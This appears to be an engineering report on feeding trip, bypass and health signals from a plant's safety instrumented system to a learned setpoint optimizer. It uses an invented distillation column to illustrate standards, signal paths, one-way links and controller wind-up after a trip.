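# Trip and bypass signals from plant safety systems to learned process optimizers

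## How the control system, the safety system and the optimizer fit together

In a process plant, such as an oil refinery or a chemical works, the control system holds temperatures, pressures and flows at chosen values. A separate safety system shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. Many plants also have an optimizer, software that keeps changing the chosen values so that the plant earns more or burns less fuel. Some engineers now fit the optimizer to plant data instead of writing its model by hand. The safety system and the optimizer act on the same equipment, often with no direct link between them. Problems can start when the optimizer keeps adjusting equipment that the safety system has already shut down.

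### Control loops and the optimizer above them

The first set of computers is the control system, or DCS (distributed control system). It runs hundreds or thousands of small loops. Each loop reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target value (the setpoint), and moves a valve or changes a pump's speed to close the gap. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the second edition of the process industry's safety standard IEC 61511, calls this the "basic process control system" and defines it as the system that makes the process run as its owners want and performs no safety function with a formal integrity rating.

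Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) similarly says in *Functional safety* that companies normally design control systems for flexible operation and maximum production, not for accident prevention, although control failures often lead to accidents. HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* lists the explosions at the Buncefield fuel depot and BP's Texas City refinery among the major accidents in which poor control of process conditions, or risks from electrical equipment, played a main or underlying part.

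*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual control hierarchy, which has loops at the bottom. At the top, software makes economic decisions about production levels every few hours or days. Below it, a supervisory controller carries out those decisions, usually by model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to plan several moves ahead. The loops then make those moves on the valves within seconds. Plants often call the middle layer advanced process control, or APC. Machine learning can support any of these layers, and can also replace the economic software or the predictive controller. A supervisory optimizer is software above the control system that rewrites setpoints every few minutes to improve an economic or energy objective. It is "learned" when its model or policy comes from data.

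*What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC*, by Buenemann, describes a commercial version from the vendor Imubit. Engineers fit neural networks to the unit's historical data, then use that model to train a controller by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) over millions of simulated runs. The controller writes to the plant's existing APC or directly to the DCS, and operators can take over at any time. The description leaves out the safety system, but it is a short marketing text by an Imubit employee, so the omission is poor evidence of what Imubit installs.

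Each layer has to be clearly slower than the one beneath it. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) explains that fast and slow controllers interfere with each other without a clear gap between their time scales. An optimizer that writes every 5 minutes can direct a loop that settles in 1 minute, but if the loop takes 20 minutes, the optimizer responds to moves that are still under way.

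The safety instrumented system (SIS) is separate from this hierarchy. It uses its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches to bring the process to a safe state. Its logic typically runs several times a second, but it may not move anything for months. Each protective action of the SIS is called a safety instrumented function (SIF). A SIF receives no economic targets, and the limits at which it acts come from a hazard study.

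### An invented distillation column

All the worked cases from here on use the same example, a distillation column with invented numbers. The column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises, and a condenser at the top cools the vapour back to liquid. In normal operation the column uses 20 tonnes of steam an hour, or roughly 11 megawatts of heat.

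The condenser limits the column's feed rate. At higher pressure the vapour condenses at a higher temperature, which widens the temperature gap between the vapour and the cooling water, so the same condenser removes more heat and the column can take more feed. Higher pressure usually makes the separation harder, which limits the gain, but over the range of interest the economic objective improves as pressure rises.

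The optimizer writes two setpoints every 5 minutes, one for column pressure and one for steam flow, and two control loops follow them. Pressure varies around its setpoint with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar. The SIS has one safety function above the optimizer and these loops, which closes a steam shut-off valve if pressure reaches 10.0 bar. This valve is separate from the control valve that the DCS moves, although both are on the same steam line.

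| Layer | Reads | Writes | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system (DCS) | Pressure, steam flow, setpoints | Positions of the steam control valve and the condenser cooling valve | About every second |
| Safety system (SIS) | Its own pressure transmitter | Steam shut-off valve, open or closed | Checks several times a second; moves the valve only on a trip |
| Optimizer | Plant measurements from the DCS, prices | Pressure setpoint and steam setpoint | Every 5 minutes |

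The margin is the difference between the operating pressure and 10.0 bar. At 9.5 bar, the column has a margin of 0.5 bar, or five standard deviations.

### Why engineers keep the safety system apart

Suppose one pressure transmitter served both the column's pressure loop and its safety function, and it stuck at 9.0 bar while the setpoint was 9.2. The loop would keep cutting the cooling to raise the pressure, because the reading would never change. The real pressure would pass 10.0 bar with the safety function still receiving a reading of 9.0. Engineers call this a common cause failure, because a single fault would have both caused the danger and removed the protection against it.

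The first edition of the standard, IEC (2003), does not allow designers to use a device from a safety function for ordinary control if its failure would both disrupt control and require that same function to act, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. For the systems as a whole, IEC requires enough separation and independence that the control system cannot compromise the integrity of the SIS. HSE asks for independence between control and safety, as far as is reasonable, even where a safety function's integrity is low or undefined.

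*Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide from the functional safety industry body The 61508 Association, lists common cause failure first among its reasons for separating the control system from the SIS. The other reasons are practical. Separation lets people change the control system without touching the SIS, makes the SIS easier to validate, protects it against unauthorised access, and reduces the analysis needed for design and verification. All of these reasons are stronger when a plant adds a learned optimizer. The Association notes that control systems change far more often than safety systems, and a learned optimizer adds periodic retraining and software with network connections.

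Separation comes in degrees. The 61508 Association describes four architectures:

- Air-gapped: the two systems share no networks, hardware or engineering workstations, and often come from different suppliers.
- Interfaced: the same, plus a data connection between the two sets of logic, typically a simple serial link.
- Integrated: separate logic on a common network, sometimes with one shared engineering workstation.
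- Common: control and safety functions in the same logic hardware.

In 2017 the integrated type was spreading and the common type was still rare. The architecture determines how hard it is to get safety status to an optimizer. An interfaced or integrated plant already has a path from the SIS to the DCS, while an air-gapped plant would need new wiring.

Independence allows such a path. A note in the 2003 edition permits the two systems to exchange operating information as long as the exchange does not compromise the SIS. A read-only report from the SIS to the DCS, and from there to the optimizer, meets that condition. A connection that let the optimizer change a trip limit would clearly violate it. The same edition bars artificial intelligence from programmable logic units that a company selects on their past record for safety functions of the second integrity level. That clause does not restrict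 software that writes setpoints to the control system.

An optimizer that isn't connected to the SIS can still change how often the SIS has to act. HSE's *Control systems* asks designers to consider how failures of ordinary control could increase the number of demands on the protection system. IEC requires the safety specification to list the assumed causes and frequency of those demands. It also forbids hazard analysts to assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). A company that adds an optimizer after the hazard study may therefore invalidate a frequency assumed in the study, even if it leaves the SIS unchanged.

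HSE also wants the control system to prevent or verify operator commands that might trigger the protection system. Setpoints from software should get at least the same check. On the same page, HSE calls the use of a learning system for direct process control "novel" and asks for an adequate risk assessment. The supporting guidance dates from 1996, and such systems are somewhat less novel now, but the reason for the assessment still applies.

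### Trips, demands and bypasses

A trip is a safety function carrying out its protective action. On the column, the SIS closes the steam shut-off valve when pressure reaches 10.0 bar. The valve stays closed even after pressure falls, because IEC requires the SIS to hold the safe state until someone starts a reset, unless the specification provides otherwise. HSE likewise accepts self-resetting trips only with a justification.

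A spurious trip has no real process cause. For example, the column is running steadily at 9.2 bar when the safety transmitter fails and reads 10.6 bar, and the valve closes. IEC classes this as a safe failure because it cannot leave the column without protection. It still stops production, and the restart brings its own risks, so IEC requires the specification to state how many spurious trips a year the plant will accept.

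A demand is an event in which the process actually reaches the condition that the safety function guards against. For example, if the cooling water pump stops, vapour no longer condenses and pressure climbs to 10.0 bar, that is a demand whether or not the valve closes. A demand usually produces a trip. When it does not, the safety function has failed when it was needed, and the plant depends on any remaining defence, such as a relief valve.

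The probability of failure on demand (PFD) measures how likely that failure is. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) defines the average PFD as the probability that a device is in a failed state when a demand arrives, averaged over the interval between proof tests. Proof tests are periodic tests that reveal hidden faults, such as a shut-off valve that has rusted open. With a PFD of 0.01 and one demand a year, the column would be unprotected during a demand about once a century on average. The margin matters because more demands raise that frequency.

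IEC sorts safety functions into safety integrity levels (SILs) by their average probability of failure on demand (PFD). SIL 1 covers average PFDs from 0.01 up to 0.1, SIL 2 covers 0.001 up to 0.01, and so on down to SIL 4. For comparison, HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action in one demand out of ten. HSE uses the PFD only for functions that face no more than one demand a year, and rates the others by their failures per hour.

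A bypass is any deliberate disabling of all or part of a safety function. For example, an engineer might turn a key switch so that high pressure can no longer close the column's steam valve. The 2003 edition of the standard used the word without defining it. The 2016 definition covers both the act and the facility for it, so it includes a key switch as well as a technician lifting a wire by hand. Names vary from site to site. *Functional Safety Glossary*, from the consultancy The Petro Solutions, lists override, defeat, disable, force, inhibit and muting as equivalents.

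A maintenance override bypasses one device for testing or repair. For example, the SIS might ignore the column's safety transmitter for two hours while a technician recalibrates it. If the function has only that transmitter, the column has no high-pressure trip during that time. Some functions have three transmitters and act when any two agree, so they keep working on the remaining pair. When a fault disables a function that has no spare device, IEC allows the plant to run during a time-limited repair only if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as the function did when it worked.

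A start-up override temporarily suspends a safety function whose trip condition normally occurs while equipment starts. For example, a safety function may stop the column's feed pump when flow falls too low. A pump at rest has no flow, so the function would block every start. The override suspends the function for, say, the first thirty seconds, and then a timer restores it.

### Feedback from the equipment to the controller

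Any controller relies on its output having a predictable effect. A thermostat works because calling for heat warms the room. If someone has shut off the gas, the thermostat keeps calling for heat and the room stays cold. An open window could produce the same temperature reading, but more heat is the right response only to the open window. Similarly, once the column's shut-off valve closes, steam flow is zero whatever the control valve does, but a zero reading could also come from a failed flow meter or an operator's decision to stop. A bypass is harder to detect because it removes protection without changing pressure, flow, temperature or any other process measurement. The controller therefore needs a separate signal for the state of the equipment.

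*Development and Experimental Evaluation of Grey-Box Models* (2019) applies this principle to a small energy laboratory. Where low-level controllers have their own logic, including safety logic, the supervisory controller's model of the system should include it. Because a small laboratory rig differs greatly from a refinery, the paper supports the principle more than any particular way of implementing it.

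HSE asks that protection systems indicate that a demand has occurred and that the necessary actions have followed. An indication on an operator's screen meets that request but may never reach the software that writes the setpoints. For the column, does the optimizer receive a signal when the steam valve has tripped, or when a technician has overridden the pressure transmitter? What should it do in each of those states? How close to 10.0 bar may it run, given that a higher pressure earns more but causes more demands? Who is tempted to bypass the safety function when trips become frequent?

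## What the safety system reports and what reaches the optimizer

An engineer who connects an optimizer to a plant starts by listing the signals that describe the state of the safety system, then traces each one from the device that produces it to the optimizer's input. For the column, these signals have to show whether the high-pressure function has closed the steam valve, whether someone has bypassed the function, and whether its transmitter and valve are working. Standards and regulations already require plants to report most of this to control-room staff, rather than to the optimizer.

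### The rules on displaying trips and bypasses

The main requirement for process plants is clause 11.7.2.4 of IEC 61511-1. In it, IEC (2016) requires the operator interface, meaning the screens and panels through which operators see the SIS, to show any status information that is critical to keeping a safety function working. IEC gives eight examples. On the column they would be:

- the stage the process has reached, such as start-up or normal running
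- a protective action that has occurred (the SIS has closed the steam shut-off valve)
- a bypass of a protective function (a key switch has disabled the high-pressure trip)
- an automatic change in the SIS after a fault, such as degraded voting
- the condition of the safety transmitter and the shut-off valve
- a loss of energy that affects safety, such as the air supply to the valve
- the results of the SIS's diagnostic tests
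- a failure of equipment that keeps the SIS within its operating conditions, such as cabinet cooling

Under two-out-of-three voting, a safety function trips when any two of its three transmitters read high. If one transmitter fails, the SIS may trip when either of the remaining two reads high, which makes spurious trips more likely, or only when both do, which makes a missed trip more likely. An optimizer that doesn't receive the degraded-voting signal would keep the same margin in both cases.

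IEC introduces the eight examples with the words "may include", so two compliant plants can display different things. Clause 11.8.3 also requires an alarm or an operating procedure to alert the operator when any part of the SIS is bypassed. The procedure could be a phone call to the control room and a line in the shift log. A plant can therefore meet the standard without producing an electronic bypass signal to send to the optimizer.

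The rule for offshore oil and gas platforms in US waters is stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General platform operations*, section 250.869 of Title 30, allows a company to bypass a safety device only for start-up, maintenance or testing, and to take only the minimum number of devices out of service. Staff must flag each bypassed device, mark it with a designated visual indicator and monitor its function until it is back in service. If the safety system is computer-based, the person on watch must sit at a control station that displays the relevant operating conditions and the bypass indicator. From there, they must be able to control the process equipment and the entire safety system, and to stop production despite the bypass. They must also stay in constant contact with the crew doing the work.

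This rule has a person stand in for the bypassed device, but it does not cover software that changes the operating conditions during the watch. Suppose a similar rule covered the column, and the optimizer raised the pressure setpoint from 9.2 to 9.5 bar during a bypass. If a cooling failure then raised the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, the person on watch would have 5 minutes instead of 8 before it reached 10.0 bar. The company would have complied fully even if it had not sent the bypass status to the optimizer.

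The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), which reproduces IEC's 2003 guidance on the first edition of IEC 61511, divides the user interfaces of an SIS into operator interfaces and maintenance or engineering interfaces. Neither category covers software that reads safety status to choose setpoints. The guidance also generally suggests keeping bypass alarms separate from the control system, which protects the alarm if the control system fails. But if the alarm exists only on a separate panel, the bypass status never enters the DCS, where most optimizers get their data.

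### Whether newer documents cover an optimizer

IEC has not replaced the 2016 clause. IEC (2026), the February 2026 pack of the whole 61511 series, still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment. IEC (2020), a technical report, explains the reasons for the clauses and for the changes from the first edition. EEMUA's *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries* (2025), from an association of companies that use engineering equipment, has headings ranging from hazard assessment to decommissioning, but none for optimizers or AI. This is weak evidence that the publication omits them, because it could cover them under a general heading such as integration.

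Standards work on AI has concentrated on AI inside the safety function, but the column's optimizer is outside it. DIN (2025), the German edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, is intended to help developers of safety-related systems apply AI as part of safety functions. According to IEC, the draft third edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508, clarifies the standard's scope on AI. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

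The government document that comes closest to addressing these signals is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. The agencies use "operational technology" to mean computers that control physical equipment. CISA advises plant owners to include AI failures in their functional safety procedures and to provide a way back to traditional automation or manual control. It also lists bypasses of safety processes as a risk of introducing AI. But CISA focuses on what a failing AI system could do to the plant, and does not ask owners to send trip or bypass status to the AI system.

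NAMUR, an association of process companies that use automation technology, addresses optimization software more directly. Its Open Architecture makes data from the core control system available to outside monitoring and optimization applications. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes the part that covers how recommendations from outside software enter the control system without endangering the plant's safety or availability. NE 178 therefore concerns the commands that an optimizer sends. Engineers at a plant that uses the architecture could add safety status to the outgoing data, but they would have to decide to do so.

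### The path from the SIS to the optimizer

On a plant where the SIS and the DCS are separate but linked, a trip signal from the column would typically pass through five stages:

1. The SIS logic sets a bit in its memory, "steam trip active", within a fraction of a second of the pressure reaching 10.0 bar.
2. A gateway, a small computer that translates between the two systems, copies the bit from the SIS about once a second.
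3. The DCS stores the bit as a tag (a named value), shows it on the operator's screen and may raise an alarm.
4. A data server makes selected DCS tags available to other software.
5. The optimizer reads the tags on its input list every 5 minutes.

The last two stages commonly use OPC (Open Platform Communications), a family of standards for exchanging plant data. Two suppliers of learned optimizers describe connecting their products to the DCS by OPC. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) covers Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning station, and *Deep Learning Optimization to Improve Refinery Operations* (Linares and Spinner) covers the software of Linares and Spinner's company, oPRO.ai.

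Engineers have to configure the signal at every stage, and if they leave it out at one stage, no later stage receives it. They usually leave it out at the last stage, the optimizer's input list. A DCS may already have a tag for the steam trip because operators need the alarm, while the input list contains only the pressures, flows, temperatures and prices that the modelling team asked for.

Signals can also lose detail on the way. Operators may need only one lamp for a whole unit, so the SIS may combine twenty bypass bits into a single bit meaning "some bypass is active". An optimizer could not use that bit to distinguish a bypass on a pump's vibration trip from one on the column's pressure trip. The opposite problem occurs when the DCS has a bit for each device. The consultancy Kenexis allows operators to bypass SIS inputs but not outputs, so a typical bypass signal identifies a transmitter.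 According to guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards, several safety functions may share one component. Someone therefore has to keep a list of which functions each transmitter serves, or the bypass signal cannot be used to determine which functions are unavailable.

The path also delays the signal. The gateway and the DCS add perhaps 2 seconds, but the optimizer's 5-minute cycle can add up to 300 seconds. If the column trips just after the optimizer reads its inputs, the optimizer uses the old status for almost 5 minutes and may write new setpoints in that time. The DCS receives the signal almost at once, which is a good reason to let fixed logic there act on it first.

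### How signals get lost

An optimizer that reads the trip signal every 5 minutes can miss a short trip. Because the SIS holds the safe state until a reset, a trip usually lasts until operators find the cause and restart, but a spurious trip on the column might last only 4 minutes. There is then a 1 in 5 chance that the trip begins and ends between two readings, and the optimizer receives "not tripped" both times. The bit that records the cause may be set for a much shorter time. If the safety transmitter reads 10.6 bar for 2 seconds and recovers, the chance that a reading catches the "pressure high" bit is 2 in 300, or less than 1%.

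Averaging can hide a trip even when the DCS has recorded it. Some data servers supply 5-minute averages, which make sense for a temperature. If a trip bit is 1 for only 1 minute, its average is 0.2, and software that rounds this to on or off will treat it as off.

Two simple measures prevent this loss. The DCS can keep its copy of the trip bit on for at least two optimizer cycles (10 minutes on the column) after the SIS clears its own. The SIS can also count trips. If the count was 14 at the last reading and is 15 now, a trip has occurred, however short it was. Neither measure requires the optimizer to send anything back to the SIS.

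Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a white paper from the safety-system supplier Schneider Electric, describes two kinds of hardwired bypass. In one, a dedicated switch connects to an input of the safety system, whose program handles the bypass. In the other, a technician electrically disconnects the sensor or valve and checks it manually. The safety system can report the first kind because its program reads the switch. The disconnection may show up as a sensor fault or may not show up at all.

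For example, a technician working on the column might wire the shut-off valve's solenoid, the electrical device that holds it open, straight to a power supply. The valve would then stay open whatever the SIS commanded. Every status bit would read normal until a demand came. The trip bit would then switch on, but the valve's position switch would still read open. The Bureau of Indian Standards mentions comparing command with position as a check on valves, but counts it as a diagnostic only if the valve regularly moves to its safe position in normal operation. The column's valve moves only on a trip, so the check would reveal the wire only after the valve had failed to close.

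Hand valves cause similar problems. Many plants have a pipe around the shut-off valve so they can test or repair it without stopping the steam, and an open hand valve in that pipe defeats the trip. The Bureau of Indian Standards says plants can manage this with either a limit switch on the hand valve that sets off an alarm, or seals and mechanical locks that staff control through procedures. Only the limit switch produces a signal for the optimizer.

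A closed hand valve between the column and its safety transmitter is harder to notice. It traps the pressure in the short pipe to the instrument, so the reading stays at, say, 9.2 bar while the column pressure changes. The control transmitter can help reveal this, because both instruments should follow the same pressure. If the control reading varies with its usual standard deviation of 0.1 bar for an hour and the safety reading changes by less than 0.01 bar, the safety transmitter has almost certainly stopped measuring the column. The DCS can make this comparison continuously with read-only data.

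Only a person can report a change that no instrument detects. The control-room operator can set a flag in the DCS when issuing the work permit and clear it when closing the permit. This depends on the operator remembering, so a limit switch is better where the plant can fit one.

Forcing a signal means replacing its real value with a fixed one in the SIS or DCS. A technician who recalibrates the safety transmitter might force its reading to 9.0 bar to prevent a trip. IEC allows forcing while the SIS remains in service only if procedures and access security are in place, and requires the plant to announce it or raise an alarm. On the DCS, a forced 9.0 looks the same as a measured 9.0 unless a flag comes with it. If the real pressure were 9.6 bar and the optimizer used the safety transmitter's reading, it would calculate a margin of 1.0 bar when the real margin was only 0.4 bar.

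Elliott, making a vendor's case for its own bypass software, notes that bypasses made with SIS engineering tools leave no record of who applied or removed them, or when. A change that leaves no trace in the SIS also cannot generate a status signal for the optimizer. Bad values are common in plant data too. Linares and Spinner list stale tags, out-of-range values, missing periods and saturated instrument signals among the problems they typically have to resolve before building a model. The same faults can reach the optimizer while it is running.

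If the gateway loses contact with the SIS, the optimizer may not receive a later trip signal, because many systems keep the last value they received. Suppose such a system loses contact at 14:00, when "steam trip active" is 0, and the column trips at 14:10. The DCS and the optimizer's input both still hold 0, as they would in normal operation.

Reversing the bit so that 1 means "healthy" solves only part of the problem. If a failed link sets every value to 0, the optimizer will receive "not healthy", but if the link holds a last value of 1, the optimizer will keep receiving "healthy". The receiver also needs a way to check that the data are fresh. The simplest is a heartbeat, a number that the SIS logic increases every second and that travels with the status bits. If the number has not changed for 10 seconds, the DCS marks every status from the SIS as unknown. The SIS itself must generate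 the heartbeat, because one generated by the gateway would keep counting after the gateway lost its connection to the SIS.

The OPC Foundation's specification for safety communication uses the same principle. The receiver restarts a timer each time it gets a response that passes checks on integrity, authenticity and timeliness. If the timer runs out before the next valid response, the receiver triggers a safe reaction. The optimizer's status link doesn't need safety-grade communication, because the SIS protects the column without it, but the rule that a missing signal does not mean "normal" is very easy to copy.

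Kenexis recommends that the SIS keep its existing bypasses when the link fails and that the failure raise a fault alarm. Operators can then remove the bypasses with a key switch wired directly to the SIS, but the DCS may still display them afterward. That error only makes the optimizer too cautious, whereas a missed trip leaves it acting on a column that has shut down.

### Why the link must be one-way

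The 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1 sets conditions for data exchange between the SIS and the DCS. A failure of the communication link must not affect the SIS's ability to reach or hold a safe state. The DCS and other connected equipment must not adversely affect any safety function. If the DCS sends data to the SIS, the plant must confirm that the right information arrived, and wrong information must not compromise safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards cites read-only access as an example of how the DCS can display a safety sensor's value without compromising the safety function.

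Some ways of making a link one-way are more certain than others. A relay contact in the SIS, wired to a DCS input, can carry a trip signal out and nothing back. A data diode, a network device with a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, does the same for large amounts of data. A software setting that makes SIS memory read-only is cheaper but easier to change by mistake. The heartbeat is even more useful with a diode, because the diode blocks requests to resend lost messages.

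The learned optimizer is the worst system to give write access to the SIS. If the column's optimizer could write to the trip limit or a bypass tag, its search would score raising the limit as an improvement, because higher pressure earns more and the objective has no term for the lost protection. This access would also let a software fault, or an intruder who had taken over the optimizer, disable the trip.

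A plant can have such a path without anyone intending it. Operators commonly apply bypasses from a DCS screen, so the DCS already has the means to write to the SIS. In its account of bypass methods, Kenexis describes two protections for that connection:

- A hardwired "bypass enable" key switch, without which the SIS ignores bypass requests. Kenexis notes its weakness, which is that staff may leave the key in the enable position for too long.
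- A confirmation sequence, in which the SIS sends the request back, and the DCS interface has to confirm it before the bypass takes effect.

The confirmation sequence catches corrupted messages but would not catch a correctly transmitted request from the wrong source. If the optimizer's OPC account can write to any DCS tag, it can write to the soft bypass switch, and the DCS might then confirm the request automatically. The plant should therefore give the account write permission only for named tags, which on the column are the pressure setpoint and the steam setpoint. The list should exclude reset commands, start-up overrides, trip limits and alarm limits.

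CISA recommends a related design in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, which has no persistent access to the plant's network. That suits software that only gives advice. An optimizer that writes setpoints needs a way to send them back, so the plant must either run it inside the control network or check its commands at the boundary. Linares and Spinner report that refinery customers prefer to run the software on their own premises for data security. Yokogawa's station sits next to the DCS in the plant's automation hierarchy.

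Even read-only access adds load to the SIS, because each read request uses some of its communication capacity. If only the DCS polls the SIS and passes the results on, the plant can add optimizers, dashboards and historians without increasing that load.

### A signal table for the column

The table lists the signals that the column's optimizer needs. "Latching" is how long a signal stays on after its cause has gone.

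| Signal | Meaning | Source | Latching | Value when communication fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam trip active | The SIS has commanded the shut-off valve closed | SIS logic | In the SIS until reset; in the DCS for 10 minutes more | Unknown, never "not tripped" |
| Trip count | Total trips since commissioning | SIS logic | Never resets | Last count, compared with the new one on reconnection |
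| Trip cause | High pressure, transmitter fault or manual trip | SIS logic | Until the next trip | Last cause, marked as old |
| Shut-off valve position | Open, closed or moving | Position switches on the valve | None | Unknown |
| High-pressure function bypassed | The trip will not act, or may not act | SIS logic, from key switch or screen request | In the DCS for 10 minutes after removal | Still "bypassed" if it was; otherwise unknown |
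| Safety transmitter fault or force | The reading is not a live measurement | SIS diagnostics | In the DCS for 10 minutes after clearing | Unknown |
| Safety transmitter pressure | Pressure as the SIS receives it | SIS input | None | Last value, marked bad |
| Manual work flag | A jumper, disconnected device or hand valve affects the function | Operator's entry in the DCS | Until the operator clears it | Kept if only the SIS link fails; unknown if the optimizer loses the DCS |
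| Heartbeat | The SIS data are fresh | Counter in the SIS logic | None | Stops changing, which sets the rows above to their values in this column |

The software needs a way to represent "unknown". An on/off tag has only two values, so the DCS needs a second tag or the quality mark that OPC can attach to each value. The data server must pass that mark on, and the optimizer must read it. Some programs discard the mark and keep the value, so an unknown state is read as on or off.

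A larger unit would have a copy of most rows for each safety function that can act on equipment the optimizer influences. The trip count and the heartbeat are easy to leave out because operators do not need them. An operator can see that a screen has frozen or find a short trip in the alarm list, but the optimizer has only the current values of its inputs.

### What suppliers have published about safety status

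Published accounts of learned optimizers emphasize energy, yield and stability. Donepudi and colleagues report that Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning controller ran a distillation column at an ENEOS chemical plant in Japan for 35 consecutive days without operator intervention and cut steam use by about 40%. Their description of the connection includes the control station, the OPC link and the DCS, but no trip or bypass input.

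The article reports that the controller resumed without retraining after a routine plant shutdown and restart, which is some evidence that the learned model still fitted the process. A routine shutdown is an easier test than a trip because operators know when it will happen and can switch the controller off beforehand. The article does not explain who or what took the controller off, or how it returned to service. The 35-day trial probably included no demand on the safety functions. If the column's safety function faced one demand a year on average, the chance of at least one in 35 days would be about 9%.

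Linares and Spinner give more detail about inputs. Their application on a train of four distillation columns that separates natural gas liquids runs every minute, with 10 manipulated variables, 25 controlled variables and 10 measured disturbances. A second application, on a complex that removes sulphur from naphtha, sends targets to the existing advanced controllers every 5 minutes. They mention automatic detection of operating modes and transitions, but do not connect these modes with trips or bypasses. The disturbance inputs would be a natural place for a safety status, since the optimizer must account for disturbances but cannot change them, but the paper does not list these inputs individually.

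One of the two applications on these column trains has run in closed loop for more than two years. If a single safety function had one demand a year on average, the chance of at least one demand in two years would be about 86%, and a four-column train is likely to have many safety functions. The operators have therefore very probably dealt with a trip while the optimizer was in service. The paper does not describe how the optimizer responded to any trip, which would be more useful to another plant than the reported 4% increase in throughput.

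Tan (2026), in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, describes Imubit's controllers as respecting "safety and equipment constraints". Such a constraint is usually a limit on a process variable, such as a maximum temperature, and a controller can respect it without any signal from the SIS. Tan also writes that the model uses the last one to two hours of plant data as context for each prediction. If the model receives no trip status, its context will include part of the shutdown for up to two hours after a restart, with nothing to mark those readings as abnormal.

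All three accounts are short and come from companies that sell the software. A supplier may also consider its handling of trips in the DCS too routine to describe, so a buyer cannot rely on published accounts. CISA advises owners to negotiate contracts that require vendors to give explicit details about AI features, and the signal table is a practical basis for that clause. The buyer can ask which rows the optimizer reads, how often, and what it does with a value marked bad. For a unit already in service, the buyer can ask for the optimizer's inputs and outputs from an hour before a real trip to an hour after the restart.

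## What happens when the optimizer keeps acting on a shut-down unit

Suppose the column's optimizer receives pressures, flows, temperatures and bottom-product purity, but none of the signals in the signal table or anything else from the SIS. After a trip cuts off the column's steam, the optimizer keeps writing setpoints every 5 minutes. Most of the harm comes later, when operators restart the column with the setpoints it left in place.

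### Wind-up on the column, minute by minute

At 14:00 the cooling water pump stops, pressure climbs to 10.0 bar and the SIS closes the steam shut-off valve. The control valve on the same pipe still follows its flow controller, which has a setpoint of 20 t/h and now measures zero flow. The controller opens the valve when flow is low, so the valve goes from half open to fully open in about a minute, although no steam passes through it.

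Without steam, the lighter component no longer boils out of the liquid, and the purity of the bottom product falls. The optimizer learned its model from normal operation, when more steam raises purity, so it adds 0.3 t/h to the steam setpoint. Five minutes later the purity is still low, and the optimizer adds another 0.3 t/h. After 20 moves the setpoint reaches the optimizer's upper limit of 26 t/h.

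| Time | Event | Steam setpoint (t/h) | Steam flow (t/h) | Control valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | SIS closes the shut-off valve | 20.0 | 0 | Half open |
| 14:01 | Flow controller reaches its output limit | 20.0 | 0 | Fully open |
| 14:05 | Optimizer's first move | 20.3 | 0 | Fully open |
| 14:50 | Tenth move | 23.0 | 0 | Fully open |
| 15:40 | Twentieth move | 26.0 | 0 | Fully open |
| 15:45 | Operator resets the trip | 26.0 | 35 | Fully open |
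| 15:51 | Pressure reaches 10.0 bar again | 26.0 | 0 | Opening again |

The restart procedure calls for 12 t/h of steam, to heat the cold column slowly, but when the operator resets the trip at 15:45, steam flows through a fully open valve at 35 t/h. During the shutdown, pressure fell to 8.0 bar, below the setpoint of 9.2 bar, and the pressure loop closed the cooling valve to raise it. The column therefore restarts with too much steam and almost no cooling. Pressure passes 9.2 bar in about 3 minutes and the loop begins to open the cooling valve, but the condenser was already near its capacity at 20 t/h of steam. About 3 minutes later pressure reaches 10.0 bar, which is a second demand on the safety function, where the hazard study would have counted only one for a cooling failure.

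Both the flow controller and the optimizer wound up here, but the usual protection covers only the flow controller. That controller adds up its error over time, and the running total (the integral term) moves the valve. *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)*, part of a Rockwell Automation controller manual, describes the usual protection, which freezes the integral term when the output reaches its upper or lower limit. With this protection, the valve on the column would still open fully, but the flow controller would recover within a minute or two of the reset. The steam would then settle at the 26 t/h setpoint, more than twice what the procedure allows, and pressure would still reach 10.0 bar.

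Without that protection, the controller would take much longer to recover. Suppose the integral term grows by 1.25 percentage points of valve opening a minute for each t/h of error. It would reach about 3,000% in 105 minutes. After the reset, the flow of 35 t/h would be only 9 t/h above the setpoint, so the term would shrink by about 11 points a minute. The valve would stay fully open for more than 4 hours unless a trip intervened.

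Real plants have had delays like this. In instrumentation.co.za's *Control loop* (2013), control-loop consultant Michael Brown describes a closed isolating valve in series with a control valve, where events follow the same sequence as in the column. An instrument foreman at a gold mine told him that one controller there took up to 11 hours to unwind after a plant trip. Brown also notes that many programmable controllers had no built-in protection against this at the time. The 11 hours are one person's recollection, but the arithmetic above gives a figure of the same order of magnitude.

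Brown's article also covers the case where one controller writes another's setpoint. When the lower controller reaches its limit and freezes, the upper one can keep integrating unless it receives a signal to freeze too. An optimizer above a flow loop has the same problem, but it rarely has an integral term that an engineer can find and freeze. Its moves accumulate in the setpoint itself, because each move starts where the last one ended.

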